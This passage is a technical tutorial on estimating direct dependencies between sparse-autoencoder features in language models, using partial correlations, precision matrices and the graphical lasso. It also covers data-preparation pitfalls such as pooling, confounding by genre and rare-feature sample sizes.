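# Estimating direct dependencies between neural network features from sparse activation data

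## Features, correlation and direct dependence

A neural network that processes text turns each word into a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks work internally, try to break these lists down into *features*, quantities that each track something recognisable, such as French text, an opening bracket or a mention of hunger. Many pairs of features correlate only because both are linked to some other feature. Estimating direct dependencies means finding the pairs that stay related after accounting for every other measured feature. The result is a graph with features as nodes and an *edge* between each pair for which the method reports a direct dependence.

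The statistical methods are well established. Psychologists use them to study relationships between symptoms, neuroscientists between brain regions, and geneticists between genes. Few studies have applied them to language models, and most of those date from 2025 and 2026.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a vector called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes this vector as accumulating the contributions of the attention layers, which move information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which work on each position separately. The simplest thing to measure is a neuron, which is one coordinate inside an MLP layer. But neurons are awkward units because a single neuron often responds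 to several unrelated things.

The usual alternative is to treat a concept as a direction in the space of internal states, and the feature's value as the strength of that direction in the current state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this linear picture as a useful approximation in some settings but does not call it a law. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines *superposition* as the representation of more features than the network has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some feature directions must then overlap, and measuring along one also picks up part of the others that overlap with it.

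To recover such directions, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds the internal state from a few active features out of a large set. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, write it as two equations, one for the encoder and one for the decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

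The internal state at one token is $h$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $z$ is the vector of $D$ feature values, with $D$ much larger than $d$. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern, and its dot product with $h$ measures how strongly the pattern is present. The function $\sigma$ sets weak matches to zero. The decoder rebuilds the state by adding the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each scaled by the value of its feature, so column $i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat h$, plus a penalty that favours zeros in $z$. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, Yin and colleagues used SAEs with $d = 768$ and $D = 32{,}768$, or about 43 features per dimension.

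The value of a feature on one token is its *activation*, and the feature *fires* when that value is above zero. Most features do not fire on most tokens. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of circuits in Google's Gemma-2-2B, used SAEs in which each feature has its own learned threshold, below which its value becomes zero. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which roughly 100 fired on a typical token, an average firing rate of about 0.6 per cent. The data for estimating a dependency graph are therefore a table with one row per token and one column per feature, in which more than 99 per cent of the cells are zero. Such tables are now easy to produce because Google has released open SAEs for all layers of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

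A graph estimated from this table describes the SAE's features, which may differ from the network's own variables. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 randomly chosen SAE features with 100 randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and found the features significantly more interpretable. However, Shi and colleagues point to SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which still scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations. The SAE's reconstruction also leaves an error term, and any information in that term is missing from the table's columns.

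### Why a correlation does not identify a direct link

Consider three quantities A, B and C, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A is a random draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The other two follow from the rules

$$B = 0.8A + 0.6\,\varepsilon_1, \qquad C = 0.8B + 0.6\,\varepsilon_2,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent Gaussian noise, also of variance 1. This is a chain, A–B–C. The correlation of A and B is 0.8, and so is that of B and C. The correlation of A and C is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although A appears nowhere in the rule for C. (Real activations, being mostly zero, look nothing like a Gaussian. The Gaussian case is simply the one in which all the arithmetic comes out clean.)

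Keeping only correlations above a cut-off does not reliably separate direct pairs from indirect ones. A cut-off of 0.7 would remove only the indirect pair, A–C, in this chain. But suppose the same dataset contains two other features, D and E, with a direct link and a correlation of 0.6. Any cut-off low enough to keep D–E would also keep A–C. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, report that this kind of thresholding is probably the most common way to turn correlations into a network, and that it has multiple problems.

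Their survey also shows that many things can take the place of B. Two genes can be active together because one protein regulates both, or because both depend on temperature and the people in the sample come from different climates. The subjects' ages or a quirk of the laboratory can have the same effect. Similar correlations arise with language. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, notes that concepts that co-occur in the data tend to fire together in the network. For example, a feature for cooking verbs and a feature for units of measure will correlate because recipes contain both.

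What separates A–C from A–B is *conditional independence*. Fix B at some value $b$. Then C equals $0.8b$ plus noise, and learning A as well does nothing to improve a prediction of C. In symbols,

$$p(a, c \mid b) = p(a \mid b)\,p(c \mid b), \qquad \text{written } A \perp C \mid B.$$

Shrivastava and Chajewska (2022), in *Methods for Recovering Conditional Independence Graphs*, give the example of studying, grades and graduation. Studying correlates with graduation, but once the grades are known, study habits provide no further information about whether someone graduates. They extend this to any number of variables with a graph in which two variables share an edge exactly when they are dependent given all the others. Statisticians call this *direct dependence*. *Marginal dependence* is dependence with no other variables held fixed.

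### Partial correlation and the precision matrix

To measure direct dependence, one can remove the linear effect of the other variables from both members of a pair and correlate what is left over. That number is the *partial correlation*. In the chain, the best linear prediction of C from B leaves the residual $C - 0.8B = 0.6\,\varepsilon_2$. The same step for A leaves $A - 0.8B$. Since $\varepsilon_2$ is independent of both A and B, the two residuals have correlation zero. With a single control variable there is a shortcut:

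$$\rho_{AC\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{AC} - \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{1-\rho_{AB}^2}\,\sqrt{1-\rho_{BC}^2}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.64}{0.36} = 0.$$

The numerator is the observed correlation minus the amount that the route through B can supply. If the observed correlation is positive but smaller than that amount, the partial correlation is negative. For example, if the correlation of A and C were 0.5 and the other two correlations were unchanged, the partial correlation would be −0.39. *Partial correlation networks of Gaussian processes* (2026) found such a reversal in the Jura dataset, which contains measurements of seven heavy metals. Copper and cadmium have a positive association overall but a negative one after conditioning. The positive association came from each metal's link with zinc.

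With thousands of control variables nobody wants to run this pair by pair. Matrix inversion gives every partial correlation at once. Put the covariances of the chain in a matrix $\Sigma$ and take its inverse $\Theta$, the *precision matrix*:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.64 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.64 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Theta = \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 & 0 \\ -2.22 & 4.56 & -2.22 \\ 0 & -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}.$$

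*Joint Precision Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the covariance matrix mixes direct and indirect dependencies. Here, the covariance matrix has no zeros, but the precision matrix has a zero in the entry for A and C. In a chain of a hundred variables built by the same rule, all 4,950 pairs would correlate to some degree, but only the 99 neighbouring pairs would have nonzero precision entries.

Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues (2016), in *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data*, give the formula that converts precision entries into partial correlations:

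$$\rho_{ij\,\cdot\,\text{rest}} = -\frac{\Theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Theta_{ii}\,\Theta_{jj}}}.$$

For A and B this gives 2.22 / √(2.78 × 4.56) ≈ 0.62. Because of the minus sign in the formula, negative entries in $\Theta$ correspond to positive links. The value is lower than the original 0.8 because C, now held fixed, accounts for part of what A and B share. A partial correlation depends on which variables are controlled for, so it is a poor guide to how strong a link "really" is.

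The same zeros turn up if one forgets about matrices and regresses each variable on all the others. Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, state the connection: the coefficient of variable $j$ in the regression for variable $i$ is $-\Theta_{ij}/\Theta_{ii}$, so a zero in the precision matrix is a zero coefficient and the other way round. The diagonal has a use too, since $1/\Theta_{ii}$ is the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. For the chain:

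| Variable to predict | Coefficient on A | Coefficient on B | Coefficient on C | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| C | 0 | 0.80 | – | 0.36 |

The regression coefficient linking A and B is 0.80 or 0.49, depending on which feature is the outcome, but it is nonzero either way. The coefficient linking A and C is zero in both directions. The graph can therefore be found either by estimating the whole precision matrix with the graphical lasso or by fitting one regression per feature with neighbourhood selection.

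The zeros above come from the true covariance matrix, but an analyst has only a sample. Epskamp and colleagues point out that inverting a sample covariance matrix gives no partial correlation of exactly zero, so the graph has an edge between every pair of features. For a dictionary of 32,768 features, that is about 537 million edges. Both estimators therefore penalize the size of the entries or coefficients, which pushes the small ones to zero.

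A zero in the precision matrix is equivalent to conditional independence if the variables are Gaussian. For other distributions, a zero partial correlation rules out only a linear relation between the residuals, and the two features can still depend on each other in other ways.

### What an edge leaves open

Even a perfectly estimated edge has no direction. The matrix $\Sigma$ above came from A → B → C, but the reversed chain C → B → A yields the same matrix, and so does a B that drives both A and C. Epskamp and colleagues therefore describe the undirected graph mainly as showing which variables predict each other. In this example, the value of B is enough to predict A or C.

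An edge can also appear between two independent variables if both affect a third. Let A and C be independent with variance 1, and let $B = 0.6A + 0.6C$ plus enough noise to give B a variance of 1. The correlation of A and C is zero, but their partial correlation given B is −0.56, because among cases with the same B, a higher A tends to go with a lower C. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that, in data without hidden causes, the precision-matrix graph contains every true causal link plus extra edges between variables that share an effect. The graph's edges can therefore be treated as candidates for causal links.

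The condition "without hidden causes" matters because an unmeasured variable can create an edge between features that don't directly depend on each other. If B had not been measured in the original chain, there would be nothing to condition on, and A and C would have an edge with a partial correlation of 0.64. Waldorp and Marsman work through the case in which one unmeasured variable drives all the measured ones, and the graph connects every pair. In their three-variable example, no entry of the precision matrix is zero. An edge is therefore direct only relative to the features included, and an SAE always leaves something out.

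### Three meanings of "direct"

Interpretability researchers also call links "direct" in two senses largely unrelated to conditional independence, and they switch between these senses with little warning.

In the statistical sense described above, two features are directly dependent if they remain dependent given the other measured features. This dependence is defined over a population of texts. As Yin and colleagues stress, the model's activations are deterministic, so the same prompt always produces the same values. All the variation in the data comes from the choice of text, and a different collection of texts can produce a different graph from the same network.

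In the computational sense, a link is direct if the network contains a path from one feature to another that passes through no other measured feature. The residual stream makes such paths easy to calculate, because the input to a later layer is a sum of what earlier components have added. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this for features from transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. An earlier feature adds its decoder direction, scaled by its activation, to the stream. The later feature's encoder takes a dot product with the stream. The contribution is then

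$$z_{\text{early}} \times \left(f_{\text{enc}}^{\text{late}} \cdot f_{\text{dec}}^{\text{early}}\right),$$

and it is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. Paths through attention need one more step. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats the attention computations, the normalisation terms and the MLP nonlinearities as constants at the values they took on the given prompt, which makes the remaining computation linear. What comes out is a graph for that one prompt.

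In the causal sense, feature B depends on feature A if changing A and running the rest of the network changes B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) provides an example of how this differs from the computational sense. Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the Qwen-3 family prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The models had features for "accountant" that were active before either word appeared. Setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an", so they have a causal effect on it. Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the intervention while freezing all other features at their original values, which leaves only the path that bypasses those features. The effect was much weaker because most of the influence ran through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an".

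An intervention without the freezing step measures only the total effect, so it cannot separate these routes. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its edges from features to the model's choice of verb form as "fuzzy", because a feature may affect the verb directly, through other features, or both. Some features in that study affected the verb but had no connection to the rest of the feature graph.

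Two features can have a strong statistical edge but no path between them. They can also have a path but no edge, for instance when one feature raises the other along one route and lowers it by the same amount along a second route through something unmeasured.

### Edges within a layer and between layers

When an edge joins two features of the same layer, there is normally no path between them. At a given token position, the encoder computes all features of the layer in one step from the same vector $h$. The formula for feature $i$ contains only $h$, row $i$ of the encoder matrix and a bias, so setting one feature to zero after the encoding does not change the others at that layer and position.

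TopK encoders are a partial exception because they keep the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero (*Metonymic Circuits* used $k = 1{,}024$). A strong feature can therefore cause a weaker one to be set to zero. But this competition happens in the SAE or transcoder, and the model under study has no such step.

Same-layer edges must therefore have other sources. One is the text, in which some things tend to occur together. Another is a shared cause in an earlier layer. If B is in layer 5 and A and C are in layer 6, a graph of layer 6 alone will again contain the spurious edge of 0.64 between A and C, because conditioning on the other features of layer 6 need not remove B's influence. The third source is the encoder. Where the direction of one feature overlaps with the encoder row of another, part of the first feature's activation is added to the measured activation of the second.

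Neuroscientists have long made the same distinction. Masuda and colleagues explain that edges in a "functional" brain network represent correlated signals between regions, while edges in a "structural" network represent anatomical connections, and that an edge in the functional network does not imply one in the structural network. A same-layer feature graph is a functional network in this sense. It can indicate which concepts belong together in the model's data, but it does not show how features are connected inside the model.

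Causal influence runs forward through the computation. Within one forward pass, a feature can affect features in later layers, either at its own token position or, through attention, at later ones. When a model generates text, each new token becomes input for the next pass, so influence can also return to an early layer at a later position. The order of the layers gives a direction to the edges of a graph between layers, which the precision matrix does not. Yin and colleagues use this order when they regress the features of a later layer on those of an earlier one and allow no coefficients from later layers to earlier ones.

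The order of computation determines the direction of an edge but doesn't explain why the edge exists. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues found an edge from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to a feature in layer 12 for words ending in "-self". They call it spurious and suspect that the two concepts often appear in the same sentence in the data. Their procedure makes such pairs more likely because it averages each feature over all the tokens of a sentence, so two words at opposite ends count as occurring together. Another edge runs from a feature for eating in layer 8 to one for hunger in layer 9, the reverse of how a person would order the two. The regression alone can't show whether the earlier feature in either pair affects the later one. Testing that requires changing the earlier feature and running the model again.

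## Preparing the activation data

Before estimating a graph, an analyst has to decide what each column and row of the data table represents and which texts to use. Any of these decisions can create or remove edges.

### Choosing the variables

SAE features are the usual columns, but neurons have the advantage of being part of the network itself, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the case against neurons rests partly on measuring them in the wrong place. They tested how many units are needed to reproduce subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B ("the parents are", "the parent is") by keeping the most important units and setting all the others to their average values. When they measured neurons inside the MLP, before the matrix that produces its output, about 200 were enough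 to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, which is comparable to SAE features. Under one scoring method, circuits built from the MLP's outputs were about 100 times larger.

"Sparse" in that title means few neurons matter for one behaviour. Llama's activation function outputs exactly zero only when its input is zero, so most of its neurons are nonzero on most tokens. This dense data suits ordinary covariance methods better than SAE data does, but an edge between two neurons is hard to interpret when each responds to several unrelated things.

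Transcoder features describe how an MLP layer computes its output from its input, so an analyst can compare the estimated links between them with the network's weights. They are better suited to a graph of what the MLP layers do, while SAE features are better suited to a graph of which concepts are present together at one layer.

### Choosing the unit of observation

The smallest row is one token. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted two features in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B as co-occurring only if both fired on the same token. Other researchers pool tokens into larger units. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues split documents into blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features fired anywhere in each block. Yin and colleagues took one observation from each input to the model.

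Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used sentences. Their rule takes the strongest activation of feature $v$ in sentence $s$ and compares it with a threshold:

$$m_{s,v} = \max_{i \in s} z_{i,v}, \qquad X_{s,v} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_{s,v} > \theta_v \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_{i,v}$ is the activation of feature $v$ on token $i$, and $X_{s,v} = 1$ means feature $v$ is present in sentence $s$. The threshold $\theta_v$ comes from the feature's own distribution of sentence scores, so a feature that always fires weakly can still count as present.

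Pooling activations over each sentence changes what a correlation measures, from whether the model represents two features at the same position to whether they tend to appear in the same sentence. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 sentences of 20 tokens each, with one feature that fires on the word "doctor" and another that fires on "hospital". Each feature fires on one token in each of 100 sentences, and 80 sentences contain both words. No token is both words, so the features never fire on the same token, and their correlation over the 20,000 tokens is −0.005. Over the 1,000 sentences, it is 0.78.

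Pooling can also make independent features correlate when the units differ in length. Suppose two independent features each fire on 1 per cent of tokens, and half the units have 10 tokens and half have 100. Each feature appears in about 10 per cent of the short units and 63 per cent of the long ones. Because long units are more likely to contain both features, the correlation of their presence across all units is 0.31. Blocks of equal length, like those of Li and colleagues, avoid the problem. Averaging each feature over the tokens of a unit also avoids it, but weakens brief signals. An activation of 10 on one token becomes 1 in a 10-token unit and 0.1 in a 100-token unit.

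### Choosing the corpus

The graph depends on which texts are in the corpus, and mixing genres adds edges between features that are independent within each genre. Suppose two features fire independently, each on 2 per cent of the tokens in computer code and never in ordinary prose. If a tenth of the corpus is code and the rest is prose, they fire together ten times as often as expected from their overall firing rates.

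Genre can dominate a graph in this way. Li and colleagues ran documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, through Gemma-2-2B and grouped its features by how often they fired in the same blocks. When they divided the features into two groups, one contained features active on code and mathematics, and the other contained features active on English prose. This split reflects the mix of text in the Pile, but biology texts would be more useful for studying how a model organises biology. An analyst who needs a mixed corpus can estimate a separate graph for each genre and check which edges recur across genres.

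### Dependence between neighbouring tokens

The usual formulas for statistical error assume that the rows are independent. Tokens from the same document are not. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long a feature's signal lasts after it fires. They checked how strongly the model's state some tokens later still pointed in the feature's direction, on a scale where 1 is the full rise at firing and 0 is the average level. In both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in control texts stitched together from sentences of different documents. Part of the persistence therefore comes from the document as a whole. The speed of fading varied widely between features. (This is a measurement of the model's state. The SAE feature itself may have stopped firing, so the dependence in the table could be weaker.)

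*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that combinations of the previous 500 states could explain up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's state. This is partly because any 500 vectors span a sizeable part of the space, but the states were also much more structured than an artificial signal whose statistics did not change with position.

Dependent rows carry less information than their number suggests. For documents of equal length, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size:

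$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the total number of tokens, $m$ is the number per document and $\rho$ is the correlation between two tokens of the same document. For an edge, the relevant $\rho$ is that of the product of the two features' values. Take a million tokens and a correlation of only 0.01, which is an illustrative figure, since neither study provides one. If the tokens come from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, they are worth about 91,000 independent tokens. If they come from 10,000 extracts of 100 tokens, they are worth about 500,000. Many short extracts beat a few long documents, at least for token-level questions.

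The same dependence can make a weak edge look reliable. A common check is to estimate the graph again on resampled data and see whether the edge reappears. Suppose two features co-fire 40 times, all in one long document. If the analyst draws tokens at random with replacement, nearly every resample contains about 40 co-firings and the edge looks stable. If the analyst draws whole documents instead, about 37 per cent of the resamples omit that document and therefore lack the edge. Resampling should therefore use whole documents. Any split of the data into one part for fitting and another for choosing the penalty should also keep documents whole, because otherwise near-copies of the same rows end up in both parts.

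### How much data rare features need

An SAE with 131,072 features for Gemma 2 27B had on average 133.7 of them active per token on web text, in a study that estimated a feature graph one regression at a time. The average firing rate is

$$p = \frac{133.7}{131{,}072} \approx 0.00102.$$

Two independent features with this rate fire on the same token with probability $p^2 \approx 1.04 \times 10^{-6}$, or about once per million tokens. An analyst who looks at 100,000 tokens and sees no co-firing has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the two features avoid each other. The probability of no co-firing in $n$ independent tokens is

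$$(1-p^2)^n \approx e^{-np^2},$$

which falls to 5 per cent at $n = \ln 20 / p^2 \approx 2.9$ million. If dependence between tokens cuts the effective sample size by a factor of 11, as in the example of the 1,000 long documents, the requirement rises to about 32 million.

These figures assume that both features fire at the average rate. Clarke and colleagues found that a small subset of features was active on very many tokens. These features raise the average, so a typical feature fires less often than the average suggests. A pair of features that each fire at a tenth of the average rate requires 290 million independent tokens.

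Positive links are much easier to find than negative ones. If one feature fires on half of the tokens where the other does, 100,000 tokens contain about 51 co-firings, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. A sample large enough to detect features that fire together more often than chance can therefore be far too small to detect features that fire together less often than chance.

But even a clear excess can arise by chance, because this dictionary has 8.6 billion pairs of features. If all its features were independent and fired at the average rate, about 1,400 pairs would still co-fire ten or more times in a million tokens, though the expected count for each pair would be one.

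Pooling activations by sentence reduces the amount of data needed. In sentences of 20 tokens, a feature with an average firing rate appears in about 2 per cent of sentences if its firings are independent. About 7,300 sentences, or 147,000 tokens, are then enough to make zero co-occurrences between two such features surprising, compared with 2.9 million tokens without pooling. However, the estimated dependencies then describe which features appear in the same sentence, rather than which fire on the same token.

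### Dropping and rescaling features

A feature that never fires in the sample is called dead. Its column has no variance, so its correlation with any other feature is undefined and it can be dropped safely. Removing other features is riskier. This leaves the scores of the remaining pairs unchanged in a co-occurrence graph, but in a graph of direct dependencies, the removed feature becomes a hidden common cause and may create edges among the features that remain. A feature that fires on nearly every token may be uninformative as a node, but if its strength varies, it is safer to include it in the estimation and leave it out of the drawing.

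Some features respond to position, and it is often better to deal with these by deleting rows. Clarke and colleagues found strong co-occurrence in Gemma-2-2B that came from the marker at the beginning of each text, so they ignored all activity on that marker, the end marker and padding. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, two features that both fire on the opening marker coincide at least once per 1,024 tokens, whereas two average features would coincide by chance once per million tokens.

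Deleting the markers does not remove slower changes along the text. Lubana and colleagues found that a state's correlation with earlier states depends on its position in the sequence, and that the states vary in more independent directions as the text goes on. Two features that both fire more often late in a document will correlate for that reason alone. Estimating the graph separately on early and late positions would show which edges depend on position.

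The columns also need a common scale, because the graphical lasso and neighbourhood selection both penalise numbers whose size depends on the units of measurement. This is usually done by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Rare features then take extreme values when they fire. An on/off feature with a rate of 0.00102 has a standard deviation of 0.032, so each firing lies 31 standard deviations above the mean. If a feature fires once in a million tokens, that firing lies 1,000 standard deviations above the mean, and a single row determines all the feature's links.

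Taking logarithms of the activations compresses the largest values, and reducing activations to on or off removes differences in strength, which can matter. Clarke and colleagues describe a pair of features for "some of" and "all of" that fire together on intermediate phrases. As the first weakens and the second strengthens, the text moves from "many of" towards "almost all of", and an on/off table loses this change. Such a table also needs a cut-off for "on". Clarke and colleagues used 1.5 for GPT-2 small, and Li and colleagues used 1 for Gemma-2-2B.

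Subtracting the mean turns every zero into a small negative number, so the full table has to be stored. For 10 million tokens and 131,072 features, this takes 5.2 terabytes at four bytes per number, while storing only the nonzero values and their column numbers takes about 11 gigabytes. It is better to keep the table sparse and account for the means in the covariance formula, by computing $X^\top X/n$ and subtracting the products of the means.

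### Co-occurrence graphs as a baseline

The simplest graph one can build from the prepared table links features that are often present in the same unit. If $X$ is the on/off table, the matrix $C = X^\top X$ contains the number of units in which each pair appears together, and its diagonal contains the number in which each feature appears at all. Clarke and colleagues and Winnicki and colleagues both convert these counts to Jaccard similarity, which divides the units that contain both features by the units that contain at least one:

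$$J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa} + C_{bb} - C_{ab}}.$$

Li and colleagues compared five such measures and found that groups based on the phi coefficient best matched the geometry of the features' directions. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two on/off columns, so keeping the pairs with the highest phi means thresholding correlations, which *Introduction to correlation networks* warns about.

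Clarke and colleagues found structure in these graphs by comparing the observed co-firings with the number expected under independence. Some pairs co-fired much more than expected, though this excess shrank as the dictionary grew. Many other pairs co-fired much less than expected, but that result is harder to trust for large dictionaries. The largest dictionary had 49,152 features, of which about 30 fired per token. Two independent features with average firing rates would then be expected to co-fire 0.76 times in a sample of two million tokens, so a count of zero is weak evidence that a pair co-fires less than expected.

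Winnicki and colleagues built their graph from a biology textbook, using SAEs with about 65,000 features per layer. Many active features track punctuation, formatting or general textbook prose, so they filtered the features first. They kept features that were present in at least 0.05 per cent of the target units and reached a minimum total activation, and dropped the least frequent fifth in each layer. They ranked the rest by how much more active they were than in a history and a geology textbook, and by how strongly they concentrated in particular parts of the biology book. An automated judge then assessed up to 30,000 candidates on whether the concept was visible in example sentences, belonged to biology and was distinctive.

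In the sentence-level graph, 87 per cent of the total edge weight joined features with the same main chapter. The share was 81 per cent for paragraphs, 58 per cent for subchapters and 23 per cent for whole chapters. The model and the book were the same in each case, so the choice of unit alone caused the difference. One likely reason is that large units contain so many features. For example, two independent features that each appear in half of all chapters have an expected Jaccard similarity of about one third, although their expected phi is zero. The high share for sentences is also not a fully independent test, because features were selected for the graph partly by how concentrated they were within parts of the book.

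Features can co-occur without depending on each other directly, whatever unit or filter is chosen. Suppose a feature for breathing is present in 10 per cent of sentences. Features for lungs and for oxygen each appear in half of those sentences, independently of each other, and nowhere else. Lungs and oxygen then have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 and a phi of 0.47, so a co-occurrence graph will probably join them. But among the sentences about breathing, the presence of one does not change the probability of the other. In real data, Winnicki and colleagues found an edge between a feature for "yellow" and one for national parks that came mostly from sentences about Yellowstone.

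Co-occurrence graphs also miss features that exclude each other. Jaccard similarity can't go below zero, so two features that rarely fire together score near zero and get no edge in a graph that keeps only the strongest scores. These pairs matter because they can belong to the same concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can divide a continuous concept such as temperature among several features that each cover part of the range, and when one of them fires the others tend not to. On synthetic data with known groups, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model that allows both positive and negative links between on/off features, and the links it estimated lined up with the true groups. In real activation data, finding a negative link between two features of average rarity takes millions of tokens.

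## Estimating the whole graph with the graphical lasso

Inverting the true covariance matrix of the A–B–C chain gave an exact zero for the indirect pair, but a sample covariance matrix $S$ may have no inverse. Cai, Liu and Luo (2011) point out in *A Constrained ℓ1 Minimization Approach to Sparse Precision Matrix Estimation* that $S$ is singular whenever there are more features than observations. Once the means are subtracted, the activations from 50,000 tokens span at most 49,999 directions. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, at least 81,073 independent combinations of features therefore have zero sample variance, and inverting $S$ would mean dividing by zero.

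Even with enough tokens to make $S$ invertible, its inverse can be far from the true inverse covariance matrix. For example, if 131,072 independent Gaussian features each have variance 1, the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix (the variances along its principal directions) all equal 1. With a million independent tokens, the eigenvalues of $S$ range from about 0.41 to 1.86, and inverting $S$ magnifies the errors in the small ones. Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues (2008) note in *High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence* that this problem persists if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations.

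### The penalised likelihood

The graphical lasso replaces inversion with an optimisation. It chooses the positive definite matrix $\Theta$ that maximises

$$\log\det\Theta \;-\; \operatorname{tr}(S\Theta) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{i\neq j}|\Theta_{ij}|.$$

The first two terms are, up to constants, the log-likelihood of Gaussian data with precision matrix $\Theta$. Without the third term, $\Theta = S^{-1}$ maximizes the objective if $S$ is invertible. The third term penalizes each off-diagonal entry by $\lambda$ times its absolute value. This penalty grows at the same rate however small the entry is, so an entry stays at exactly zero if moving it away from zero would improve the log-likelihood by less than the penalty. A squared penalty would shrink entries without removing them, because its slope approaches zero as the entry does.

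Ravikumar and colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution for any positive $\lambda$, even when $S$ is singular, provided that every feature has some variance. Dead features have none, which is another reason to drop them. Published versions differ on whether to penalise the diagonal. The formula above does not, so it leaves the variances unchanged. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, do penalise it, which adds $\lambda$ to every fitted variance.

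Let $W = \hat\Theta^{-1}$ be the covariance matrix that the fitted model implies. At the solution,

$$W_{ii} = S_{ii}, \qquad W_{ij} = S_{ij} + \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat\Theta_{ij}) \ \text{ if } \hat\Theta_{ij}\neq 0, \qquad |W_{ij}-S_{ij}|\le\lambda \ \text{ if } \hat\Theta_{ij}=0.$$

A positive link has a negative precision entry, so its fitted covariance is exactly $\lambda$ below the observed covariance. A pair has no edge only if the covariance implied by the rest of the graph is within $\lambda$ of the observed covariance.

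### Solving it one column at a time

General-purpose solvers cannot handle this problem beyond a few tens of variables, according to Banerjee, El Ghaoui and d'Aspremont (2007), in *Model Selection Through Sparse Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. One of their alternatives is to update a single row and column of $W$ while holding the rest fixed, a scheme called block coordinate descent. Friedman and colleagues turned each update into a *lasso* regression, which is an ordinary regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. With an unpenalised diagonal, the procedure is:

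1. Start with $W = S$.
2. Pick a feature $j$. Let $W_{11}$ be $W$ without row and column $j$, and let $s_{12}$ hold the sample covariances between $j$ and the other features. Find the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise $\tfrac12\beta^\top W_{11}\beta - s_{12}^\top\beta + \lambda\sum_k|\beta_k|$.
3. Replace the covariances in row and column $j$ of $W$ with $W_{11}\beta$.
4. Go on to the next feature, and keep cycling until $W$ stops changing.
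5. Compute the precision entries from the final coefficients, as $\hat\Theta_{jj} = 1/(W_{jj} - \beta^\top W_{11}\beta)$ on the diagonal and $-\hat\Theta_{jj}\beta$ off it.

Step 2 needs an inner loop, which updates one coefficient at a time:

$$\beta_k \leftarrow \frac{\operatorname{soft}\!\big(s_k - \sum_{l\ne k}W_{kl}\beta_l,\ \lambda\big)}{W_{kk}}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the entry of $s_{12}$ for feature $k$. The function $\operatorname{soft}(x,\lambda)$ moves $x$ towards zero by $\lambda$, or returns zero if $x$ is within $\lambda$ of zero, which produces the exact zeros.

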